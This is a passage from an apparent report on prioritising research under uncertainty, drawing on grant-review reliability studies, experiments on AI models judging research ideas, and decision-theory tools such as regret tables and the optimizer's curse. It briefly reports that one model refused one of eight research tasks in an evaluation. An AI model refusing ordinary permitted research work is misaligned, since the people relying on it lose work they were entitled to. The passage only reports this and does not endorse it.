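The strongest results come from repeated tasks whose outcomes can be checked. An employer hires many people and sees how they perform, and a forecaster who answers a hundred questions can learn how often her 70% predictions come true. An AI safety nonprofit may choose a main agenda only once every two years and never find out whether another would have reduced risk more. However, some of the techniques' benefits do not depend on knowing which option was best.

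Staff can test the consistency of their ratings by having two people rate the same proposals separately and comparing the results. If the raters' errors are independent, neither rater's scores can correlate with the proposals' true value by more than the square root of the correlation between the two raters. For example, if their scores correlate at 0.25, neither can correlate with the true value by more than 0.5. Averaging four such raters would raise the limit to about 0.76. These are upper limits, and the actual accuracy could be zero if everyone is rating the wrong qualities. The next section covers how well grant reviewers do on this test.

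The staff's scores will probably differ more than they expect. Kahneman and his colleagues report that when organizations check, supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more in their evaluations. If the nonprofit finds differences that large, the order of the options in its scoring table may depend mostly on who scored them.

Calibration on short-range forecasts also carries over. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The staff could write down predictions that bear on their choice and whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether two companies will install the monitor by June, or whether the next generation of models will evade it in tests. A researcher who made ten predictions every three months would have 80 after two years. If she said 70% each time, was well calibrated, and the events were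 unrelated, the share that came true would usually be within about 10 percentage points of 70%. A larger gap would suggest that she was miscalibrated.

At least one major funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy, had developers build a calibration game to train its staff. The game should help grantmakers state probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen, but nobody has shown that it leads them to choose better grants.

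No question in the first two years of the tournament stayed open longer than 418 days, so its results provide little evidence about forecasts of a ten-year theory. Short-range forecasting should help most with the monitor and the evaluation infrastructure. For the theory, the staff could at least forecast how fast AI will advance over the next year, since that affects how long the theorists have to finish.

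Critics and premortems can also be useful when nobody knows the right answer, because a team can recognize a serious problem once somebody mentions it. An hour-long premortem takes little time compared with two years of work by twelve people. The staff should judge the premortem by whether they changed the plan afterward, rather than by how worried they felt.

The evidence for scoring rules applies better to hiring than to choosing research agendas, because the nonprofit would not have to assume that results from employers carry over to agendas. It will also hire more often than it chooses agendas, and it can see how its recruits perform. It could rate every applicant on the same work sample and structured interview, add the scores with equal weights, and compare the totals with performance a year later.

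## How well research projects are selected in science and industry

Like the invented nonprofit, public funders of science must decide which research to pay for before anyone knows the results. They usually ask several experts to score each proposal, then fund the best-scoring proposals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has done this for decades. Researchers can use its records to check whether the experts agree with one another and whether the projects they preferred did better.

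### Do reviewers agree?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers disagreed about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who read a proposal than on its content. A team member quoted by Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, said that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

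NIH reviewers also meet in panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), by two of the same researchers, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a different panel would probably have reached a different opinion. The nonprofit's staff should therefore not take agreement at the end of a meeting as evidence that they are right.

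These 25 applications were unusually similar in quality. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that NIH eventually funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision. Statisticians have since pointed out that agreement can look like zero in such a narrow group even when it is good across all applications. Reviewers seem to find bad proposals easier to recognize. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top ones. However, a narrow range of quality doesn't fully explain the low agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed a set of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had rejected, and agreement was still low.

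*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimated that reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was only 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews an application usually received. By the square-root rule in the previous section, the correlation with true quality could be at most 0.42 to 0.54 for one reviewer's scores and 0.71 to 0.81 for the averages. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers for each application.

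Training reviewers may not help much. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable habits, such as always being harsh. Hesselberg and colleagues also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clear evidence that any method works.

Reviewers agree more at some funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants. But agreement doesn't always help a funder choose between applications. At one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores differed by the fewest points but had the lowest reliability, because nearly every application received a similar score.

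### Agreement among AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how much researchers agree about AI safety proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals for empirical projects, all written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

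Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, it matched 49% of the time. Discussion alone therefore did not bring separate pairs closer together, just as it did not at NIH. Agreement did rise for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were of this kind. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement reached 83%, but only 19 comparisons qualified.

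Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on future AI systems. In another 21%, they differed over importance, tractability and novelty, or over how to combine them. A scoring table with fixed weights mainly addresses this third kind of disagreement. The nonprofit could address misreadings more easily by asking each reviewer to summarize a proposal and letting the proposers correct the summary.

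The sample was only ten people, and they compared short projects rather than agendas. Still, the result suggests that the consistency check from the previous section is worth running on safety proposals too.

### Do scores predict results?

An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 offers fairly encouraging evidence that peer reviewers can identify better projects. Among applicants with similar backgrounds in the same field and year, a peer-review score that was worse by one standard deviation, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The gap was larger for exceptional work, with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

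Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that went on to be in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

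The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score five percentile points better was associated with about 48 more citations on average, a large difference given that the median grant had 128. But individual grants varied so much that the score is a poor guide to which of two good proposals will do better. An agency that makes thousands of grants can benefit from even a small average advantage, while a nonprofit that chooses one agenda every two years could easily pick the project with the better score and get the worse one. Some of the advantage may also be an artifact, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

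Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a project improves safety. A paper could receive hundreds without making any AI system safer, and a monitor that prevents an accident might never appear in a journal.

### What funded projects cannot show

Both analyses include only projects that NIH funded. This makes reviewers look worse at prediction than they are, because it leaves out the proposals that were easiest to judge. If *r* is the correlation between scores and results among all applicants, the correlation among funded ones is roughly:

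r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here *u* is the spread of scores among funded applicants divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder accepts the top 20%, *u* is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would fall to 0.26 among the funded ones, even though the reviewers were equally skilled in both groups.

Fang and colleagues' result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. Applying the formula in reverse gives an estimate of about 0.19 among all applicants. This correction is rough because citations do not follow a bell curve, but it suggests that the missing proposals explain only part of the weak prediction.

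A funder may also have reasons for funding projects that scored badly. About 1% of the grants in the larger analysis scored worse than the 50th percentile, and these did better than the overall trend would predict. NIH staff had probably seen strengths in them that the reviewers missed. Anyone who compared them with ordinary grants could wrongly conclude that bad scores don't predict worse results.

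No correction can recover what the rejected projects would have achieved. If reviewers turn down a brilliant idea and its author gives up, the funder's records won't show the mistake. A funder could find out how often this happens by funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random.

### The penalty on novelty

These mistakes would be especially harmful if reviewers tended to reject unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether reviewers do this in a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, and the team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the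 published literature.

After adjusting for topic, the author's record and features of the text, the team estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. Scores rose slightly with a little novelty, but the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them it was about 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues defend the larger estimate on the grounds that it stayed stable when they added more controls. But they could not randomly vary how novel a proposal was, and they acknowledge that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average. In that case reviewers would be right to give them lower scores, although a funder that wants a few large successes might still fund some of them.

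The evidence on expertise is stronger because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Safety experts might therefore be hard on particular projects in their own fields, even if they favor those fields when ranking research areas. If a theorist reviews the nonprofit's theory project and an engineer with no background in theory reviews the monitor, they will probably find different kinds of fault, and their scores will not be comparable. Having both people review both projects would avoid this.

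### Predicting which AI idea will work

AI research offers a cleaner test of prediction than biomedicine does, because researchers can run two methods on the same tests and see which scores higher. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. A pair might be two ways of getting an AI model to ignore its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the tests in the paper.

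The team gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 researchers who knew the topics, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search for older papers, was right on 29. Chance could explain the difference. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not judge, the trained system was right 77% of the time. It was right 63.6% of the time on a set of unpublished projects, whose results it could not have seen.

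Models without this training got about half the pairs right. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted any inconsistent pair of answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%. Their description of the result as no better than guessing therefore slightly understates the models' performance.

Later work suggests that records of past experiments are useful for prediction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small trained models could match or beat the leading general models, but did not test whether the forecasts help people choose ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used predictions to decide which experiments to run. With a fixed budget, giving the predicting model knowledge from earlier experiments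 in the same setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%. Keeping good records of failed experiments may therefore help an organization choose later ones better.

### Choosing experiments and choosing agendas

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models choose a series of experiments. Its eight AI research tasks included improving a model's training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each participant had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Participants only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill could not decide the outcome.

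The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but the result was almost the same on the other seven. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

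One part of the experiment resembles a test of structured planning. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, think for longer while its experiments ran. When it did, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, much as the start-up founders learned to do. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty interval includes zero improvement. The extra thinking could also have helped in other ways, such as by leading the model to search the literature more widely.

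Choosing experiments within a task is much easier than choosing an agenda because someone else has already picked the problem and defined success. In *TasteVal*, participants could see a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The invented nonprofit has no score for comparing theory, monitoring, and evaluation infrastructure. A model like Opus 5.5 might find the quickest way to improve the monitor's detection rate even if nobody had asked whether the nonprofit should build a monitor.

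Being good at one of the two skills also doesn't seem to guarantee being good at the other. Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on those four tasks when it could see its scores, but it was close to chance at predicting which safety proposals the researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment preferred. The best model in that experiment, Claude Fable 5, predicted correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. These figures measure agreement with people's opinions, so a model could also lose points for correctly judging a proposal that the researchers had misjudged.

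Nobody has yet closed the gap between the two kinds of test. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents propose and rank small experiments, but gave every experiment the same resources. It recommends that the next study give agents and human researchers a fixed budget to divide among their own ideas. That would come closer to testing prioritization, although the agents would still be choosing among small experiments.

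### Setting priorities in health research

Health researchers have developed formal ways to choose topics before anyone writes a proposal. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) created a widely used scoring method:

1. The organizers define the population, the time frame and the criteria. Typical criteria are whether research could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent and whether it would reduce inequality.
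2. Experts propose research questions, which the organizers combine into one list.
3. Experts judge each question on each criterion, usually with 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for undecided.
4. The organizers average the answers, sometimes with weights from a wider group of people, and report how far the experts agreed on each question.

The last step would have been useful for the ranking of 105 safety research areas, which reported the spread of opinion for only fifteen of them. But averaging works poorly when one criterion is essential. Suppose the nonprofit's theory project scores 0.1 for whether research could answer its question and 0.9 on the other four criteria, while the monitor scores 0.7 on all five. The theory project ranks higher, with an average of 0.74 against 0.70, even though almost nobody thinks it can succeed. The organizers could prevent this by setting a minimum score for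 that criterion.

The James Lind Alliance, based in the UK, gives more influence to the people affected by the results. It forms partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians for particular health conditions. Each partnership surveys these groups for questions that matter to them, removes those that research has already answered and makes a shortlist through a second survey. Workshop participants then agree on the ten most important. A safety organization could similarly ask the engineers who would read a monitor's alerts what they need. The engineers might want fewer false alarms, while researchers were trying to catch rarer attacks.

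Funders sometimes act on these lists. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, which supports the alliance, has invited funding applications that address priorities from the lists, though it may have wanted to fund some of the same topics anyway. No known study of either method has compared the resulting research with research on topics chosen another way, so it is unclear whether either method leads to better research.

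### Reviews at set stages

Industrial companies often select projects in steps. In a stage-gate process, a project passes through stages such as a feasibility study, development and testing. Before each stage, managers review the project at a "gate" against criteria they set beforehand. They can approve the next stage, stop the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Early stages cost little, so the company learns something about many ideas before it spends heavily on a few.

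Drug companies work in a similar way because clinical trials become larger and more expensive as a drug advances. AstraZeneca began using a framework to judge whether a project has the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial prospects. It later reported that a much larger share of its candidate drugs were succeeding. But the company made this before-and-after comparison itself, and it also reduced its number of projects over the same period. A company can raise its success rate just by refusing risky projects, including some that would have been worth the risk, so the total value of the successful drugs would be a better test.

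Review gates work only if managers are willing to stop projects and new evidence arrives between reviews. The monitoring team would have such evidence after three months, but the theorists probably would not. Using the same dates and criteria for both would favor the monitoring project for reasons unrelated to its value.

### Lotteries and small first grants

If reviewers can recognize bad proposals but cannot rank good ones, a funder could choose among the good ones without ranking them. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH choose among these at random or according to its program priorities. They also argue in *Research Funding* that the existing system is inadequate for prioritizing applications. New Zealand's Health Research Council had adopted a lottery for one of its grant programs by 2015.

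A lottery would save reviewers' time, and because it works like a randomized trial, researchers could use it to measure what a grant achieves. But it would also discard some of the information in reviewers' scores. In Fang and colleagues' data, funding the better-scored half of the top 20% would have brought roughly 48 more citations per grant than a lottery, though this figure isn't adjusted for the trend over time. Reviewers would still decide which proposals enter the lottery, so a bias against very novel ideas could still exclude them. Applicants might also submit more proposals that are only adequate if better ones no longer improved their odds.

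A lottery makes less sense for an organization with only three options, because luck may not even out over so few choices. The nonprofit could still use one to end a debate. Its staff could agree in advance to draw lots if the gap between the scores of the two best options was smaller than the usual difference between two people scoring the same option. They would lose little expected value and might save weeks of argument.

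Small first grants deal with weak prediction by buying better evidence. Suppose a funder has $3 million and ten proposals that each need $1 million, and that two in ten such projects would work. If it funds three at random, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. It could instead spend $1 million on ten pilot studies and use the rest to fund two projects, preferring those that passed. The value of the pilots depends on how well they separate good projects from bad ones:

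| Kind of project | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Chance that at least one funded project works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilots, three projects funded | | | 49% |
| Like the monitor | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Like the theory | 30% | 20% | 44% |

These figures are invented, but they show that pilots can do harm. When a pilot provides little evidence about a project's prospects, the funder would do better to skip it and pay for a third full project. Small grants have other drawbacks. Researchers spend time applying for the next one, good specialists may not leave a secure job for three months' funding, and a team that needs to pass will choose a pilot it expects to pass. If AI keeps making experiments cheaper, pilots will become more attractive for work like the monitor, but this won't help the theorists unless AI can also test their ideas sooner.

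## What formal models say about choosing under deep uncertainty

The comparison of pilot studies in the previous section was a small formal model. It used invented chances of success to calculate which spending plan would do best if those chances were right. Decision theorists have built more general models of this kind. A team can use them to see what its assumptions imply, but not to show that the assumptions are true or that people who use models decide better.

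### Three agendas and three futures

Suppose the nonprofit's staff consider three futures. Advanced AI could arrive soon (within three years), at medium range (in three to ten years) or late (after that). They score how much good each agenda would do in each future, with 0 meaning none and no upper limit:

| Agenda | Soon | Medium | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 5 | 2 |
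| Evaluation infrastructure | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The theory is very valuable if the mathematicians finish before AI arrives, and worthless if they don't. The monitor is very valuable if AI arrives soon and worthless if it arrives later, because it suits the AI agents of the next few years. Shared test environments are fairly useful whenever AI arrives.

An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of that future. Some of the staff think the probabilities are 20% for soon, 30% for medium and 50% for late. For them, theory has an expected value of 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.7. Others think AI will come faster and reverse the first and last figures:

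| Probabilities (soon, medium, late) | Theory | Monitoring | Evaluation infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The first group should choose theory and the second should choose monitoring, even though they agree on every payoff. If the staff thought both groups were equally likely to be right, they could average the groups' probabilities to get 35%, 30% and 35%. Infrastructure would then have the highest expected payoff, at 4.65, compared with 4.35 for theory and 4.30 for monitoring, although neither group had ranked it first.

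### Regret and splitting the staff

The staff may be unable to agree on any probabilities. They could instead compare how much regret each option risks. If AI arrives late, for example, monitoring yields 2 when theory would have yielded 9, so its regret is 7. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The last two rows of this table show what happens if the nonprofit splits its staff and each team's results are proportional to its size:

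| Choice | Regret if soon | Regret if medium | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation infrastructure | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half theory, half monitoring | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One quarter theory, three quarters infrastructure | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |

Infrastructure is the best single agenda by this rule, but an even split between theory and monitoring does slightly better. The split in the last row has the smallest maximum regret of any. With twelve researchers, it puts nine on infrastructure and three on theory.

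This insurance lowers expected value. With proportional returns, the expected value of a split is a weighted average of the agendas' expected values, so it can never beat the best single agenda. Under the first group's probabilities, the nine-and-three split has an expected value of about 5.0, compared with 5.7 for putting everyone on theory.

Small teams may also lose focus when they diversify. Two half-sized teams each need a leader, and each may lack a skill that the other has. In this example, the even split beats infrastructure only if a half-sized team achieves at least 45% of what a full team would. The nine-and-three split is more fragile, because three theorists may be too few to achieve anything. Its largest regret would then rise from 3 to 5.25, which is worse than infrastructure alone. But a half-sized team might achieve 60% of what a full one would, because the last few people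 to join a project often add less than the first. The even split's largest regret would then fall to 2.4.

A funder can diversify without this problem by paying for two full teams at different organizations. The nonprofit should therefore check what the rest of the field is doing before it splits a team of twelve. If several groups already build monitors, the field has that insurance even if the nonprofit doesn't build them too.

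### Working out when to change course

The staff can also calculate how far their beliefs would have to move before they should switch. Hold the probability of the medium future at 30% and call the probability of "soon" *s*. The expected values are then:

- theory: 7.5 − 9*s*
- monitoring: 2.9 + 4*s*
- evaluation infrastructure: 5 − *s*

Theory is best when *s* is below about 31%, infrastructure from there to 42%, and monitoring above that. Colleagues who put *s* at 5% and 25% disagree a lot about AI but have no reason to argue about the agenda, since theory is best at both values. A disagreement between 25% and 35% is worth discussing because it changes which option is best.

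A trigger should be something everyone can observe rather than a probability, because people can always say that their probability has not changed. For example, the staff could ask whether any AI system will, by next summer, complete a research project that takes a skilled person a month. They might give this a 60% chance if advanced AI is coming soon, 40% if it is at medium range and 20% if it is late. If it happened, the first group's probability of "soon" should rise from 20% to 35%, with medium also at 35% and late down to 29%. Infrastructure would then be the best agenda. If it did not happen, theory would still be the best.

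Changing agendas also sets work back. If the setback is worth half a point, the staff should not move from theory to infrastructure until *s* reaches 37.5%. A team that ignored the setback could change direction with every new AI model and finish nothing.

### What information is worth

The nonprofit could spend time on forecasts, interviews or a formal planning process before it chooses. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing rather than choosing now. Its upper limit is the value of perfect information. If the first group could find out which future was coming, it would choose monitoring in the soon case, monitoring or infrastructure in the medium case, and theory in the late case. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.2. Choosing theory now gives 5.7, so perfect information is worth 1.5.

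No planning process provides perfect information, and planning uses up money that could pay for research. Suppose it takes a tenth of the budget, or 2.4 researcher-years out of the 24 that twelve people work in two years, and so reduces every payoff by a tenth. If *x* is the share of the 1.5 points that planning delivers, the nonprofit breaks even when:

0.9 × (5.7 + 1.5*x*) = 5.7

This gives an *x* of about 42%, which is a demanding standard. Waiting to see whether an AI system completes the month-long project would be worth only 0.2 points, or 13% of the value of perfect information. That would justify spending at most about 3.4% of the budget, or 0.8 researcher-years, before counting what the nonprofit would lose by starting late.

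The calculation helps most in deciding which questions not to investigate, because information that cannot change the choice has no value for making it. If theory would still rank first whether two or five companies wanted a monitor, the staff need not survey companies before choosing an agenda. However, the calculation covers only the listed options. At ARIA, the UK funder that cancelled its competition, the useful discovery was an option nobody had listed, and a table like this one does not account for the value of finding a fourth option.

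### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders in and around AI safety start with a different formula. According to the EA Forum's page on the framework, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version, which the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours presented. It defines each factor as a ratio:

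- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the three ratios are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose the world spends $20 million a year on monitoring AI agents, so another $1 million is a 5% increase. If each 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, the money solves 0.5% of it. If solving 1% of the problem is worth 40 units of good, the $1 million does 20 units. If the world already spent twice as much, the same $1 million would be only a 2.5% increase and would do 10 units. The survey of 105 research areas multiplied ratings of agreement instead of these ratios, so its scores do not measure good done per dollar.

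People often guess at tractability because they have no data on it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies less between problems than importance does. The argument assumes roughly logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable than normal would then need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the progress that a normal problem makes with one. Few problems that people seriously consider should be that hard.

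In *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations), Lizka considers the formula useful for quick comparisons of narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes. She trusts it much less for broad or speculative problems. One mistake is to define the problem more broadly for one factor than for another. The nonprofit might count the benefit of preventing every harmful act by an AI agent but only the money going to groups that call their work "monitoring". It would miss the security teams at AI companies and make the field look more neglected than it is.

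Analysts can also mistakenly make a project look better by defining its problem more broadly, which Lizka calls the "cause-stuffing pump". Her example starts with vaccinating 100 people, then adds 100,000 more who live in a war zone and are extremely hard to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold. If the analyst assumes that tractability can fall at most a hundredfold, the project looks at least ten times better, even though the next dollar would still vaccinate the same people.

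There may also be a hard limit on how much of a problem an approach can solve. Lizka thinks that no amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero, so "share of the whole problem solved" overstates what more research can do. Returns also do not always diminish. Shared test environments could become more valuable as more companies use them, and earlier spending would then make the next dollar more useful.

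The formula can also mislead when nobody knows how hard a problem is, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives open questions in AI alignment as a possible case. Suppose mathematicians have spent a total of 90 years working on a theorem without proving it. If the proof takes exactly 100 years of work, ten more will certainly be enough. But if it could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 years, with each tenfold range equally likely, the middle estimate is still 100, yet the chance of success in the next ten years is only about 2%.

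If three rough guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of three, and their errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven. To choose among its three agendas, the nonprofit would do better to follow another of Lizka's suggestions and write down what the extra people in each team would produce.

### Why the best-scoring option disappoints

Estimation errors matter most at the top of a ranking. The top option is usually there partly because it is good and partly because someone overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, because the bias comes from picking the highest one.

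The size of the effect depends on how many options there are. Suppose all the options are equally good and each score contains independent random error. The winner will look too good by the following amounts on average:

| Number of options | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

With 100 options, the highest-scoring option looks two and a half standard deviations better than it is, where a standard deviation is the typical size of an error. This is a reason to discount the top scores in the survey of 105 areas.

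The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula in which the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If half of it does, the overestimate for 100 options falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their earlier paper gives figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is the best one 73% of the time, but its true value still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The earlier paper reported this shortfall as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

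The remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average for options of its kind:

corrected value = *a* × estimate + (1 − *a*) × average

*a* = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal tested this with simulated charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. For half of them, which titotal calls grounded, the estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50, so *a* is 0.8. For the other half, the speculative charities, it was 200, so *a* is 0.2. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate. Correcting every estimate before picking the highest gave the best results.

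This could change the nonprofit's choice, because its estimate for theory is the least reliable of the three. Suppose it gives that estimate a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.8, and assumes that a typical agenda is worth 4 points. Under the first group's probabilities, theory falls from 5.7 to 4.3 and infrastructure only from 4.8 to 4.6, so infrastructure wins. But if a typical agenda is worth 5 points, theory scores 5.1 and infrastructure 4.8. Theory moves ahead of infrastructure when the assumed average passes 4.5, and nobody knows the average value of a safety agenda that precisely.

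Commenters on lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raise the same objection, that the correction depends on a prior estimate that is itself a guess. Analysts can partly avoid guessing by estimating the prior's average and spread from the options themselves. The statistician's note *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says that Smith and Winkler, and a separate paper a year later, both used this kind of hierarchical analysis. But the method needs many similar options, and the nonprofit has three dissimilar ones.

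The correction is better suited to grant reviewing, because a funder has many proposals and can measure how consistent its reviewers are. The weight *a* is the reliability of a score, which was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review at the Norwegian funders in the previous section. If one reviewer there scores a proposal two points above average, the funder should expect it to be only about half a point better than average, and less than that if the reviewers have errors in common.

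When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers all the scores without changing their order. Overestimating the winner and choosing the wrong winner are therefore separate problems, as *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows for business experiments. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected estimates did best at limiting regret, while the best way to predict the winner's true performance depended on how different the options were. Even when the correction doesn't change the nonprofit's ranking, it still matters for what the nonprofit promises its funder.

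The charity evaluator GiveWell uses a partial version. Titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programs by 0.13, because the main evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse. It considers such a correction hard to do well and believes that its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces the problem.

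### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for people who cannot agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, and Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. It has five steps, which a group may repeat several times:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
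2. Analysts use a computer model to simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They search the results for the few conditions that best explain when a plan fails.
4. The group compares what it would gain and lose with each option under those conditions.
5. It revises the plan, often by adding signposts to watch and actions to take if they change, and the analysts test it again.

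People who disagree about what is likely can often still agree on what would break a plan. They may also agree on a repair.

The three-agenda example is small enough to show the idea without a computer model. Instead of choosing probabilities, the staff could consider every possible combination for soon, medium and late, and count them all equally:

| Agenda | Combinations in which it has the highest expected value | Combinations in which it is within 2 points of the highest |
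|---|---|---|
| Theory | 40% | 75% |
| Monitoring | 40% | 76% |
| Evaluation infrastructure | 20% | 90% |

Infrastructure is seldom the best choice, and a team that counted only how often each option came first would rank it last. But it is rarely far behind the best option. RDM analysts would call it robust because it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

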